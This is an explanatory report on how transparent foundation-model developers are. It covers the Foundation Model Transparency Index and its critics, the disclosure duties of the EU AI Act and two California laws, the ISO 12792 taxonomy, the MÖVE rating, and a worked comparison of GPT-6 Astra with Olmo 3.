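The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap is widest on the upstream indicators, where the four business-focused companies earned around five times as many points as the others. Wan and colleagues explain that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the risk, so it may ask about pirated training data or biased outputs, which a person using a chatbot to plan a holiday is less likely to do.

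#### Companies that wrote their own reports

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. This is partly because only a company can disclose facts that were never public, such as how it organises its staff. For 59% of the upstream indicators, no company earned a point unless it had written its own report.

The companies that took part may also have been more open to begin with. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators whose evidence must already be public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, so both explanations are probably right.

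All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, but that extra effort does not seem to explain their high scores, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36. This is weak evidence, though, because the comparison covers only seven companies, and Amazon, one of the business-focused four, scored 39, close to Google's 41.

#### Members of the Frontier Model Forum

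Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

Some members do make very similar choices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, on rewards for reporting flaws and on deleting users' data. High agreement can be misleading, however, because companies that disclose very little will agree on most indicators anyway. Midjourney and xAI scored only 14 points each, so they must have agreed on at least 72 indicators.

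Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also scored 11 points higher than the rest, but the code appeared too late to have caused the difference.

### Criticism of the index, and the replies

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) criticised the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published the month the index launched on the blog of EleutherAI, an open research collective. They argued that the index measured how well companies documented commercial products and was biased against openly released models. Their main example was BLOOMZ, the BigScience project's model. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to organisations that had.

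#### Errors and questions that do not apply

According to EleutherAI, the scorers had overlooked information in BLOOMZ's research paper and in documents linked from its model card, including who owned the computers that trained it. They had also deducted points for missing rules on use, although the model's licence contains them. EleutherAI also argued that more than ten questions made no sense for a model that anyone can download. BigScience could not know how many people BLOOMZ affected or which industries used it, and collecting such data would have meant spying on users. EleutherAI's corrected score for BLOOMZ was 85, while no developer in the published index scored more than 54.

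The index team replied in messages that EleutherAI quotes. They offered to award points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny everything someone might accuse them of.

Later editions dealt with some of these complaints. Once developers wrote their own reports, the researchers were less likely to miss a document. In 2024, StarCoder, an open code-writing model developed partly by another research collaboration, BigCode, had the highest score, also 85, on the same 100 indicators. This suggests the way the team gathered evidence lowered BLOOMZ's score more than the indicators did. For 2025, the team excluded non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. This removes the unfair comparison but leaves Olmo, one of the most fully documented language models, without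 a score.

EleutherAI also objected that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they use. Under the 2025 rules, these developers can earn the point by explaining what information they lack and why. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was among the outside experts who reviewed the 2025 indicators.

#### Rewards for paperwork

More broadly, the critics worried that companies would treat the index as a game. A rich company could hire staff to write a document for each indicator, while a small research group could not. They also argued that writing about possible harms is not transparency, just as a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out leaflets about firearm injuries. GPT-4 had earned half the points for methods and basic model information, though they thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

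The stricter indicators of 2025 address part of this objection. OpenAI's o3 earned no points for basic model information, and general statements about "rigorous filtering" of data earned none either. But effort put into reporting can still raise a score. Wan and colleagues supplied a sample answer for each indicator and found that almost all of IBM's answers copied the format. A standard format makes reports easier to compare, and IBM filled it with facts, such as the share of each language in its data, so its score of 95 reflects more than paperwork. However, Wan and colleagues describe no step in which anyone checks a company's figures against independent records, so the scores depend largely on companies' honesty.

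#### Equal weights

EleutherAI calculated that open weights and access to training data, which it considered the most basic parts of transparency, were together worth only three points out of 100. A project that released its model, data and evaluation procedures but did little else could score as low as 30. EleutherAI also noted that some topics had several yes-or-no questions, which gave them more weight without explanation.

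The authors replied that developers who release weights score on six indicators, including version numbers and change logs. The critics found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of the six. The critics were right on this point, since only one of the six depended on releasing weights.

Open weights are still worth one point in the 2025 edition. A company can earn another for data access by naming a single independent organisation that can see its training data. IBM named its auditor, though the public cannot see the data. Wan and colleagues can reasonably defend giving open weights only one point, because they measure public information and treat the release of weights as openness, a separate matter. In his introduction to the critique, Lambert instead defines transparency as "openness in good faith". He and his co-authors argue that outsiders cannot verify many of a developer's claims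 without its weights and data.

Even if one accepts the index's definition of transparency, its equal weights can make very different companies look alike. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but their results differed on 47 indicators and they satisfied only ten of the same ones. DeepSeek explained its model's architecture and much of its training compute, but disclosed nothing about monitoring after launch. OpenAI described its risk tests, its safeguards and how to report a flaw, but disclosed nothing about compute or architecture. An engineer who wants to learn how a reasoning model works would therefore get far more from DeepSeek, while OpenAI's disclosures would be much more useful to a security researcher who has found a dangerous flaw.

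## Disclosure duties in law and a rating built on them, 2024 to 2026

Reporting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, and most companies refused to do it in 2025. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has begun to make some of the same disclosures compulsory. The Act sorts models into classes with different duties and sets out separately what regulators, companies that build on a model, and the public should receive. It does not score models on transparency, but in 2026 a state-owned German company used the regulators' list of questions to rate 39 models on what their developers had published.

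### What a provider owes, and to whom

The duties fall on the provider, usually the developer, of a general-purpose AI model, a term that means much the same as "foundation model". Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text.

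The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, distinguishes three recipients:

| Recipient | What the provider supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities | technical documentation of the model and how the provider trained and tested it | on request |
| downstream companies that intend to build the model into their own products | enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act | without a formal request |
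| the public | a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on the AI Office's template | published |

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of data mining.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI*, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, requires documentation for authorities to include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the amount and origin of the training data, the computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers documentation for downstream companies, leaves out compute and energy but adds practical details, such as the software versions a company needs and the longest input the model accepts. Both annexes cover the model's architecture, number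 of parameters, licence and acceptable use policy.

#### Three classes of model

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from both sets of documentation. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A release in the G7's lowest tier, with a licence that restricts some uses, would probably not qualify.

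The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the additional duties for these models.

| Duty | Open-source model | Other model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
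|---|---|---|---|
| documentation for authorities | no | yes | yes, with test methods and results |
| documentation for downstream companies | no | yes | yes |
| copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, protecting the model against attack | no | no | yes |

Providers of models with systemic risk also have to notify the European Commission while the models are still in development. *EU AI Act*, an unofficial compliance guide, puts the threshold for this class at 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that number or designate a model for other reasons, such as how autonomously it works.

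A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. A model with 40 billion weights, trained on 12 trillion tokens, would take 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹³), or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model, but the model would need over three times as much compute to reach the threshold for systemic risk. Outsiders often can't make this estimate. They don't know how many tokens Kimi K3 was trained on, for example, so the public has to rely on Moonshot and the AI Office to classify it correctly.

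The open-source exemption treats released weights as a substitute for documentation. This is reasonable for a downstream company, which can download the model and test it, but less so for a regulator who wants to know how much energy training used or how the developer screened its data, since neither can be determined from the weights. The AI Office may therefore be entitled to less documentation on an open model than on a closed one of the same size.

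Companies that fine-tune someone else's model also have a lighter burden. If such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, the European Commission limits that company's commitments under the Code of Practice to the modification.

### The Code of Practice and its form

The annexes are short and don't specify how much detail a phrase like "information on the data used" requires. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Outside experts drafted the code, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, was vice-chair for its transparency chapter. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 53, while other providers must show the Commission by other adequate means. According to the European Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright are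 for all providers, but the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

The transparency chapter includes a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes beside each item to show who is meant to receive it. Sometimes all three groups receive the same fact at different levels of detail. The table below shows part of the form for the hypothetical model above, assuming its developer trained it for 60 days on 1,400 Nvidia H100 chips.

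| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 40 billion | 15 to 50 billion | 15 to 50 billion |
| Size of training data | 12 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | – |
| Training time | 60 days, or 84,000 H100 days | 1 to 3 months | – |
| Training compute | 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | – |
| Training energy | in megawatt-hours | the same | – |
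| How the provider obtained and selected the data | about 300 words | the same | – |
| Kinds of data source | ticked boxes | the same | the same |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | – | – | described |

The source types are web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, non-public synthetic data, and data collected by other means. A downstream company learns, for example, that a provider trained on its own users' data, but not how much. Giving companies only a range for the model's size also seems a lenient reading of Annex XII, which lists the "number of parameters" among the things they should receive.

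The form gives even the AI Office an overview rather than a technical report, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. It has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. Annex XI specifies what those results should cover only for models with systemic risk.

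Providers must offer the downstream information without being asked, but the authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary at the time. The authorities must keep the answers confidential and protect any trade secrets in them.

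The public training-data summary is the only one of these documents that every provider has to publish, including those that release open-source models. It uses the same categories of source as the form. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) say it covers the types of data and whether any of it is copyrighted. A provider that explains in the summary how it obtained the rights to third parties' data does not have to repeat this in the form.

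### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

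Providers have more time to bring older models into compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the deadline is 2 August 2027 for any model released before 2 August 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, for example, so in December 2026 the Commission could not yet penalise the company for missing documentation on that model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes, and the consolidated text of Article 53 is unchanged. It also changed who supervises the products built on these models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility when the same company, or group of companies,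 develops both the model and the system. The same applies to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ChatGPT would therefore come under the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both it and the model. A bank's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model would normally come under a national authority.

Article 50 of the Act has required separate disclosures to users of these products since 2 August 2026. For instance, chatbots have to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to label it. The Omnibus gave systems already on the market more time to comply with only one of these rules, on marking synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules require people to be told that they are dealing with AI,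 but not to be given any information about the model behind it.

### Two California laws

Two California laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 also require disclosures. Unlike the AI Act, they require most of the information to be made public.

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. According to Shen and colleagues, the summary covers the sources of the data and the purpose of each, the number of data points, and how the developer collected and cleaned the data. The developer also has to state whether it bought or licensed the data, whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether it used synthetic data. The law has no compute threshold, so a start-up with one small chatbot has the same duty as Google. It applies to any generative system released since the start of 2022 that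 Californians can use, with a few exceptions such as systems for national defence.

SB 53 applies to very few companies. It covers developers of *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 35 times the compute of the hypothetical model above. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments in each model's report. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

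| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | about 10²³ operations, with more duties from 10²⁵ | none | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | none | none | $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Main subject | the model, its data, compute and energy | training data | catastrophic risks |
| For the public | summary of training content | summary of datasets | report on each new model, and large developers' safety frameworks |
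| For the authorities | documentation on request | no separate documents | incident reports, and large developers' assessments of risks from internal use |

Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into two levels. Level 1 is a description of the data or its supply chain, such as who collected it and how much they were paid. Level 2 is access to the data, which can mean checking whether a particular document is in it, seeing part of it, or having all of it. AB 2013 and the public summary under the AI Act are both at Level 1, so neither would tell a photographer whether her pictures were in the data.

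### A common vocabulary from ISO

Laws and guidelines disagree on what transparency means. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the AI Act, an EU expert group's ethics guidelines and an IEEE standard. Almost all required transparency, but they differed on what information to provide, who should get it and at what stage of a system's life, and many of the definitions were vague.

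The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a shared set of terms in November 2025 as ISO/IEC 12792. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines transparency as the property of a system "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". It arranges the possible information into four levels:

| Level | Examples of what an organisation could describe |
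|---|---|
| Context | labour practices, consumers' needs, effects on the environment |
| System | intended and precluded uses, limitations, risk management, logging, access to internal parts |
| Model | algorithm, hyperparameters, computing hardware and costs, dependence on other models |
| Dataset | origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance |

The levels are not ranked, so a company that describes its datasets does not place above one that describes its system. The standard's scope includes no score or minimum. Regulators or the makers of an index can use the standard as a catalogue and choose what they need. For a chatbot built on another company's model, the split between system and model is useful because it shows which company should be able to supply each piece of information. The UK government's chatbot records would have fitted this split well, since they describe the system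 fully but leave the fields for the model blank.

European standards bodies have also adopted the text as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025). ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the full text (ISO, 2025).

### MÖVE: rating models on the regulators' questions

Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that makes Germany's passports, runs a benchmark called MÖVE to help public authorities choose a language model. It consists mostly of tests in German, such as summarising official documents. For the transparency rating, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026, *MÖVE*) took items from the Commission's Model Documentation Form and looked for the answers in public documents, without questioning the models.

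The resulting matrix has 21 questions. Twenty come from the form and cover only information that the AI Office can request, and the last is whether the provider has signed the code. The team searched the provider's website, the model card and the developer's technical papers. An answer earned 2 points if the information was clear and verifiable, 1 if partial and 0 if absent, for a maximum of 42. The question on signing could earn only 0 or 2.

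For example, the form requires developers to report training compute as a number of operations, to two significant figures. A developer that published "2.4 × 10²⁵ operations" would earn both points. A developer that gave only the type of chip and the number of hours would presumably earn one point, since a reader could roughly estimate the compute from those.

Two team members scored the models independently. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored them too, and disagreed with the humans on about 224 of the 819 answers (27.4%). A team member reviewed each disagreement and corrected the score where necessary. The agent may often have been wrong, so the 27.4% is not an error rate. But with this much disagreement, "partial" and "clear" seem to leave room for judgement, so a difference of one or two points between models means little.

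#### What developers had published

The 39 models scored between 18 and 38 points, with a mean of 26.9. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI Initiative designed with the AI Act in mind, came first with 38. The smaller Apertus 8B was second with 32, and eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft shared third place with 31.

The averages for each group of questions vary much more than the totals:

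| Domain | Questions | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | type of architecture, design choices, size | 97.0% |
| Model identification | version, base model, authenticity, release date | 93.6% |
| Distribution and access | ways to get the model, its licence, licences for other parts | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of AI system | 54.3% |
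| Training and data | training process, data curation, screening for unsuitable data, reducing bias | 48.4% |
| Compute and energy | training compute, training energy, how the developer measured energy | 11.5% |
| Code of Practice | whether the provider signed | 46% |

The team found no information on the energy used in training for 33 of the 39 models, and none on how developers screened out unsuitable material, such as illegal content, for 20. Only seven models had fully documented data curation. These gaps match those in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

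The question with the worst results was about the types of AI system a model is suitable for, such as conversational assistants or decision support, which developers of 38 models had not answered. Dalerci and colleagues explain that companies market these models as suitable for almost anything. A provider could also meet the form's requirement by listing the systems for which its model is unsuitable, which would be more useful to a public authority than a claim of versatility.

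The model with the lowest score, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Its developer, Nous Research, documented its own changes but did not repeat what Mistral had disclosed about the original. The Code of Practice would require a company in this position to document only its modification. The model gets no credit in MÖVE for information about the base model, so a low score can reflect the division of work between two companies as much as secrecy.

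Models from American developers averaged 28.4 points, and those from European and Chinese developers both averaged 25.6. Scores varied more among small developers than among large companies, and small developers had both the highest and the lowest score. These averages are weak evidence about whole regions, because only five models were Chinese and a few developers made most of the others.

#### Did signing the code make a difference?

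Eighteen of the models came from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, the four providers in the sample that had signed the code. These models averaged 27.6 points, compared with 26.3 for the other 21. Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal and attribute almost all of it to better documentation of how people may use the models.

Signatories' models averaged a higher total score only because the last question automatically gave each of them 2 points and the others none. Without that question, they average 25.6 points out of 40, slightly less than the others' 26.3. Signatories' models scored higher on use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but lower on training and data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on compute and energy (5.6% against 16.7%).

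MÖVE measures what providers tell everyone, but the code's signatories promise to document their models for the authorities and for downstream companies, so the ratings don't show that the code has failed. Most of the models are also too old for a fair test. According to the release dates that Dalerci and colleagues list, 33 of the 39 came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The six newer ones are the two Apertus models, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, EuroLLM 22B and Mistral Large 3.

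#### What the results leave open about closed models

Two of the questions, if applied strictly, would have penalised entire ways of distributing a model. Developers are asked for evidence that a model is authentic, such as a secure hash (a digital fingerprint for a file), and for a list of every distribution channel with its level of access. Dalerci and colleagues instead awarded full points whenever the context made the answer clear. For instance, a public page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face was enough to show how people could get an open-weight model. As they expected, nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on both questions. This lenient scoring is a sensible way to avoid punishing developers over a technicality, but it means that up to 4 of the 42 points hardly distinguish the models, and it raises the averages for identification and distribution.

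The bigger limitation is that only three of the 39 models in the sample have a proprietary licence: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Large 2.1. The sample includes none of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Bundesdruckerei's *Find the right language model with MÖVE* explains that the selection favours models that authorities can run on their own computers, with OpenAI's two closed models as a reference. This suits the benchmark's purpose, since an authority with confidential files may not be allowed to send them to an American company. By August 2026 the online comparison covered more than 40 models.

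The 97.0% figure for architecture therefore describes open-weight models, whose size and structure anyone can work out from the files. Models lost points only where their providers did not disclose the number of parameters. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Google, OpenAI and Amazon received no points for such basic information about their closed models. Closed models might do better than MÖVE's average on acceptable use policies, because a company that sells access needs rules for its customers, but three models are too few to test this.

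### A legal class and a rating measure different things

A model's legal class under the AI Act shows what its provider must disclose and to whom. MÖVE uses nearly the same list of questions but rates the model on what the public can find. Suppose two companies sell closed models without systemic risk, which puts the models in the same legal class, and both complete the Commission's form in full. The first publishes its form online, while the second gives downstream companies their part and keeps the rest for the AI Office. Both have done what the form requires, but the first would earn close to full points in MÖVE and the second might earn fewer than half.

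A model can also have a high rating and few legal duties. Apertus 70B has public weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, so its developers may well be exempt from documenting it for the authorities, unless it counts as a model with systemic risk. They still published more than any other developer in the sample.

A model's legal class does not reliably show how much regulators know about it, because the AI Office has to ask for the documentation and can ask only for what it needs. A provider could have a complete form on file that no official has read. But the AI Office could also have requested a closed model's exact training compute and energy use, and even tested the model. It would have to keep the provider's answers confidential, so MÖVE would still give that model 0 points for compute and energy, the same as a model whose developer never measured them.

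## Placing a closed commercial model in a tier

The European index leaves closed models out, MÖVE covers only three, and the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses flagships from May 2025. Anyone who wants a tier for a closed model from late 2026 therefore usually has to work it out themselves. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because OpenAI published a long system card for it and revised the card on three dates in the first month. This section compares it with Olmo 3, whose developer released almost everything.

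### Fixing the model and the date

An assessor first has to decide exactly which model, and which version of its documents, to assess. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has kept adding to the record since then:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI published or changed |
|---|---|
| 3 September | system card for GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | clearer account of how the alignment tests relate to training, and of their limits |
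| 22 September | corrected scores on HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health; appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra |
| 7 October | document on updated versions of Sol and Luna |
| 26 October | addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | addendum on another update to Luna |
| 17 November | system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

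The September entries come from the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores after a misconfigured test, so scores copied on launch day are wrong.

OpenAI also updates models without renaming them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents new versions of both models, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another Luna update three weeks later. People who looked up "GPT-6 Luna" in late September and in November would have found different documents about different versions. GPT-6.1 Terra has a new name but no system card of its own, and is covered only in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

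Scores for older models can also vary from card to card. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes this variation to the company's continued updates to its models. Two cards can therefore give different results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be correct.

Few customers use a model on its own, which further complicates placing it in a tier. ChatGPT adds classifiers that block certain exchanges, stricter rules for users under 18, and a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as high-risk, so two people could ask the same question and get different answers. A variant may also have no card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but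 not the more expensive Pro version.

The assignment below covers GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI sells it through its API, not ChatGPT or dots. It is based on the card as revised on 29 September. For Olmo 3, the assignment covers the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, and is based on the 2025 report by Ettinger and colleagues.

### Marking each item

The next step is to go through the developer's documents and mark each item as disclosed, partial, withheld or not applicable. OpenAI describes Astra's training data in one sentence, stating that the model was "trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline", in part to reduce personal information. The section on data and training omits the number of tokens, the sources, the compute and the architecture. It explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before answering, which is true of every reasoning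 model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published ten weeks earlier, disclosed slightly more. It named three broad kinds of data source that the Astra card omits: the public internet, partners, and the company's users, trainers and researchers. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, o3 earned no point for that answer because it was too vague.

An item is harder to score when the developer has published nothing about it. OpenAI must know how many chips it used to train Astra, so "withheld" is a fair description. But it may never have measured how many of its test questions also appear in the training data, in which case it has nothing to withhold. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has measured this. Most schemes give zero whether a developer withheld a figure or never measured it. This is convenient for the scorer but hides a difference that matters to customers, because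 a company that has never checked for leaked test questions doesn't know how reliable its own test scores are. Developers could easily resolve this by stating what they have not measured. IBM earned several points in the 2025 index by stating what it had not done.

"Not applicable" is for cases like the one EleutherAI raised about BLOOMZ. For example, the Allen Institute for AI cannot monitor how people use Olmo 3 on their own computers.

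### The two models side by side

The table applies four schemes to both models. The only published placement is Olmo 3's score from Artificial Analysis. The other placements follow the schemes' published rules, but the schemes' authors have not confirmed them.

| Scheme or indicator | GPT-6 Astra | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's level | API | fully open |
| Model Openness Framework | no class | Class I |
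| Artificial Analysis | 6 out of 100 | 89 out of 100 (published) |
| *Ten indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index:* | | |
| size of training data | withheld: 0 | disclosed: 1 |
| how the developer acquired the data | withheld: 0 | disclosed: 1 |
| how it filtered the data | partial: 0 | disclosed: 1 |
| an outside organisation with access to the data | none named: 0 | anyone: 1 |
| training hardware | withheld: 0 | disclosed: 1 |
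| architecture | withheld: 0 | disclosed: 1 |
| open weights | withheld: 0 | released: 1 |
| capability tests that outsiders can repeat | partial: 0 | disclosed: 1 |
| risk tests published at launch | disclosed: 1 | partial: 0 or 1 |
| monitoring after launch | disclosed: 1 | not applicable |

Solaiman classified systems by how their developers first released them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a release to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers over the following days. The release was therefore closer to restricted or staged on 3 September, and the API level fits only from about the following week. GPT-5.6 took longer to reach that level. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered it only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government.

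Under the Model Openness Framework, Astra gets no class because its weights are unavailable. Olmo 3 has the components for Class I, and its data licence is open enough because it requires only attribution. Each of its documents also needs an open licence, and a restrictive licence on a model card alone would leave it without any class.

Under Artificial Analysis's scoring, Astra gets one point for having an API but misses a second if OpenAI still hides the model's raw reasoning, as it did with the earlier models that were scored. The card's one sentence about the data and its general remark about reinforcement learning probably earn no points. That leaves Astra with 1 of 18 points, or about 6 out of 100. If the API showed everything, Astra would have 2 points and score about 11.

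Astra earns two of the ten points on the Transparency Index, which gives no credit for partial answers. Olmo 3 earns at least eight. Its developers published results on safety benchmarks, but a scorer might reasonably ask for tests of more specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Most of these ten indicators concern how a developer made its model, where OpenAI discloses least. The full index has many more on policies and customer protection, so two out of ten does not imply a total score of 20. OpenAI's total score for o3 was 35, with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A second scorer might disagree about the partial marks. In MÖVE, which has similar marks, an AI scorer disagreed with the human scorers on more than a quarter of the answers.

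### Checking the claims

A disclosed figure earns its point whether or not anyone can check it, and the amount of checking that outsiders can do differs greatly between these models. Take the compute for Olmo 3. The larger base model has 32 billion weights and trained on at most about 6.1 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

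Ettinger and colleagues report using 1,024 H100 chips for about 47 days on this. That is 1,024 × 47 × 86,400, or about 4.2 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip would have performed roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The theoretical maximum for an H100 is about 10¹⁵ per second. Running at a little over a quarter of that is plausible, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the team had reported five days instead of 47, each chip would have had to run at more than twice its theoretical maximum.

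This check shows only that the figures are consistent, so they could still be false. With Olmo 3, outsiders can also search the training text and examine the checkpoints. A complete check would require training the model again, which would cost millions of dollars.

None of this is possible for Astra, because OpenAI doesn't publish the number of weights, tokens or chips that the formula requires. If OpenAI did publish a token count, outsiders would still have to take it on trust. The EU's AI Office could ask for evidence but would have to keep it confidential. A closed model's public score for data and compute therefore depends on what its developer states, whether or not it is true, and a developer that published false figures would rank higher than one that declined to give any.

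### Gaps that pass from one model to another

A company that builds a product on Astra inherits the gaps in Astra's documentation, as the British government did with its chatbots. Even Olmo 3 inherits a gap, though a much smaller one. For preference tuning, Ettinger and colleagues generated many of the better answers with a large model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the worse ones with a small Qwen 3 model. They published these answers, so Artificial Analysis gives Olmo 3 full marks for access to its post-training data. But Alibaba has not published Qwen 3's training text. If Olmo 3 has picked up an odd political opinion from Qwen 3's answers, a researcher can find the answers that contain it but cannot trace it back to that text.

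A stricter index could rule out full marks for any model trained on the output of an undocumented one. That would probably leave very few models at the top, since developers now commonly use other models to write training examples. Naming those other models in a note beside the score would be more useful.

### One company, several tiers

Tiers depend on what a developer releases with each model, so one company's models can fall into different tiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have public weights and appear around the middle of the European index, but Astra would not qualify for the index. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3 but kept those of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched that model in mid-November 2026, according to Bloomberg.

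A model's tier can also change overnight. The Next Web reported the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The model was still at Solaiman's API level on 3 November, but its weights became downloadable the next day, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In the Artificial Analysis index, releasing a closed model's weights under the most permissive type of licence adds at least four points, equivalent to 22 on a 100-point scale, even if the developer publishes nothing more about how it made the model. A tier for K3.1 Pro would therefore be of little use for comparing models from that autumn unless it was dated.

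GPT-6.2 Astra needs a new assignment as well. OpenAI presents it as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and sells it in ChatGPT Work, in its coding agent Codex and through the API. According to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), its API name is gpt-6.2-astra and its price is 80% of its predecessor's. It would get the same results as GPT-6 Astra for Solaiman's level and the Model Openness Framework, since both depend on access to the weights. For the indexes, an assessor would have to mark its disclosure again instead of copying the old marks.

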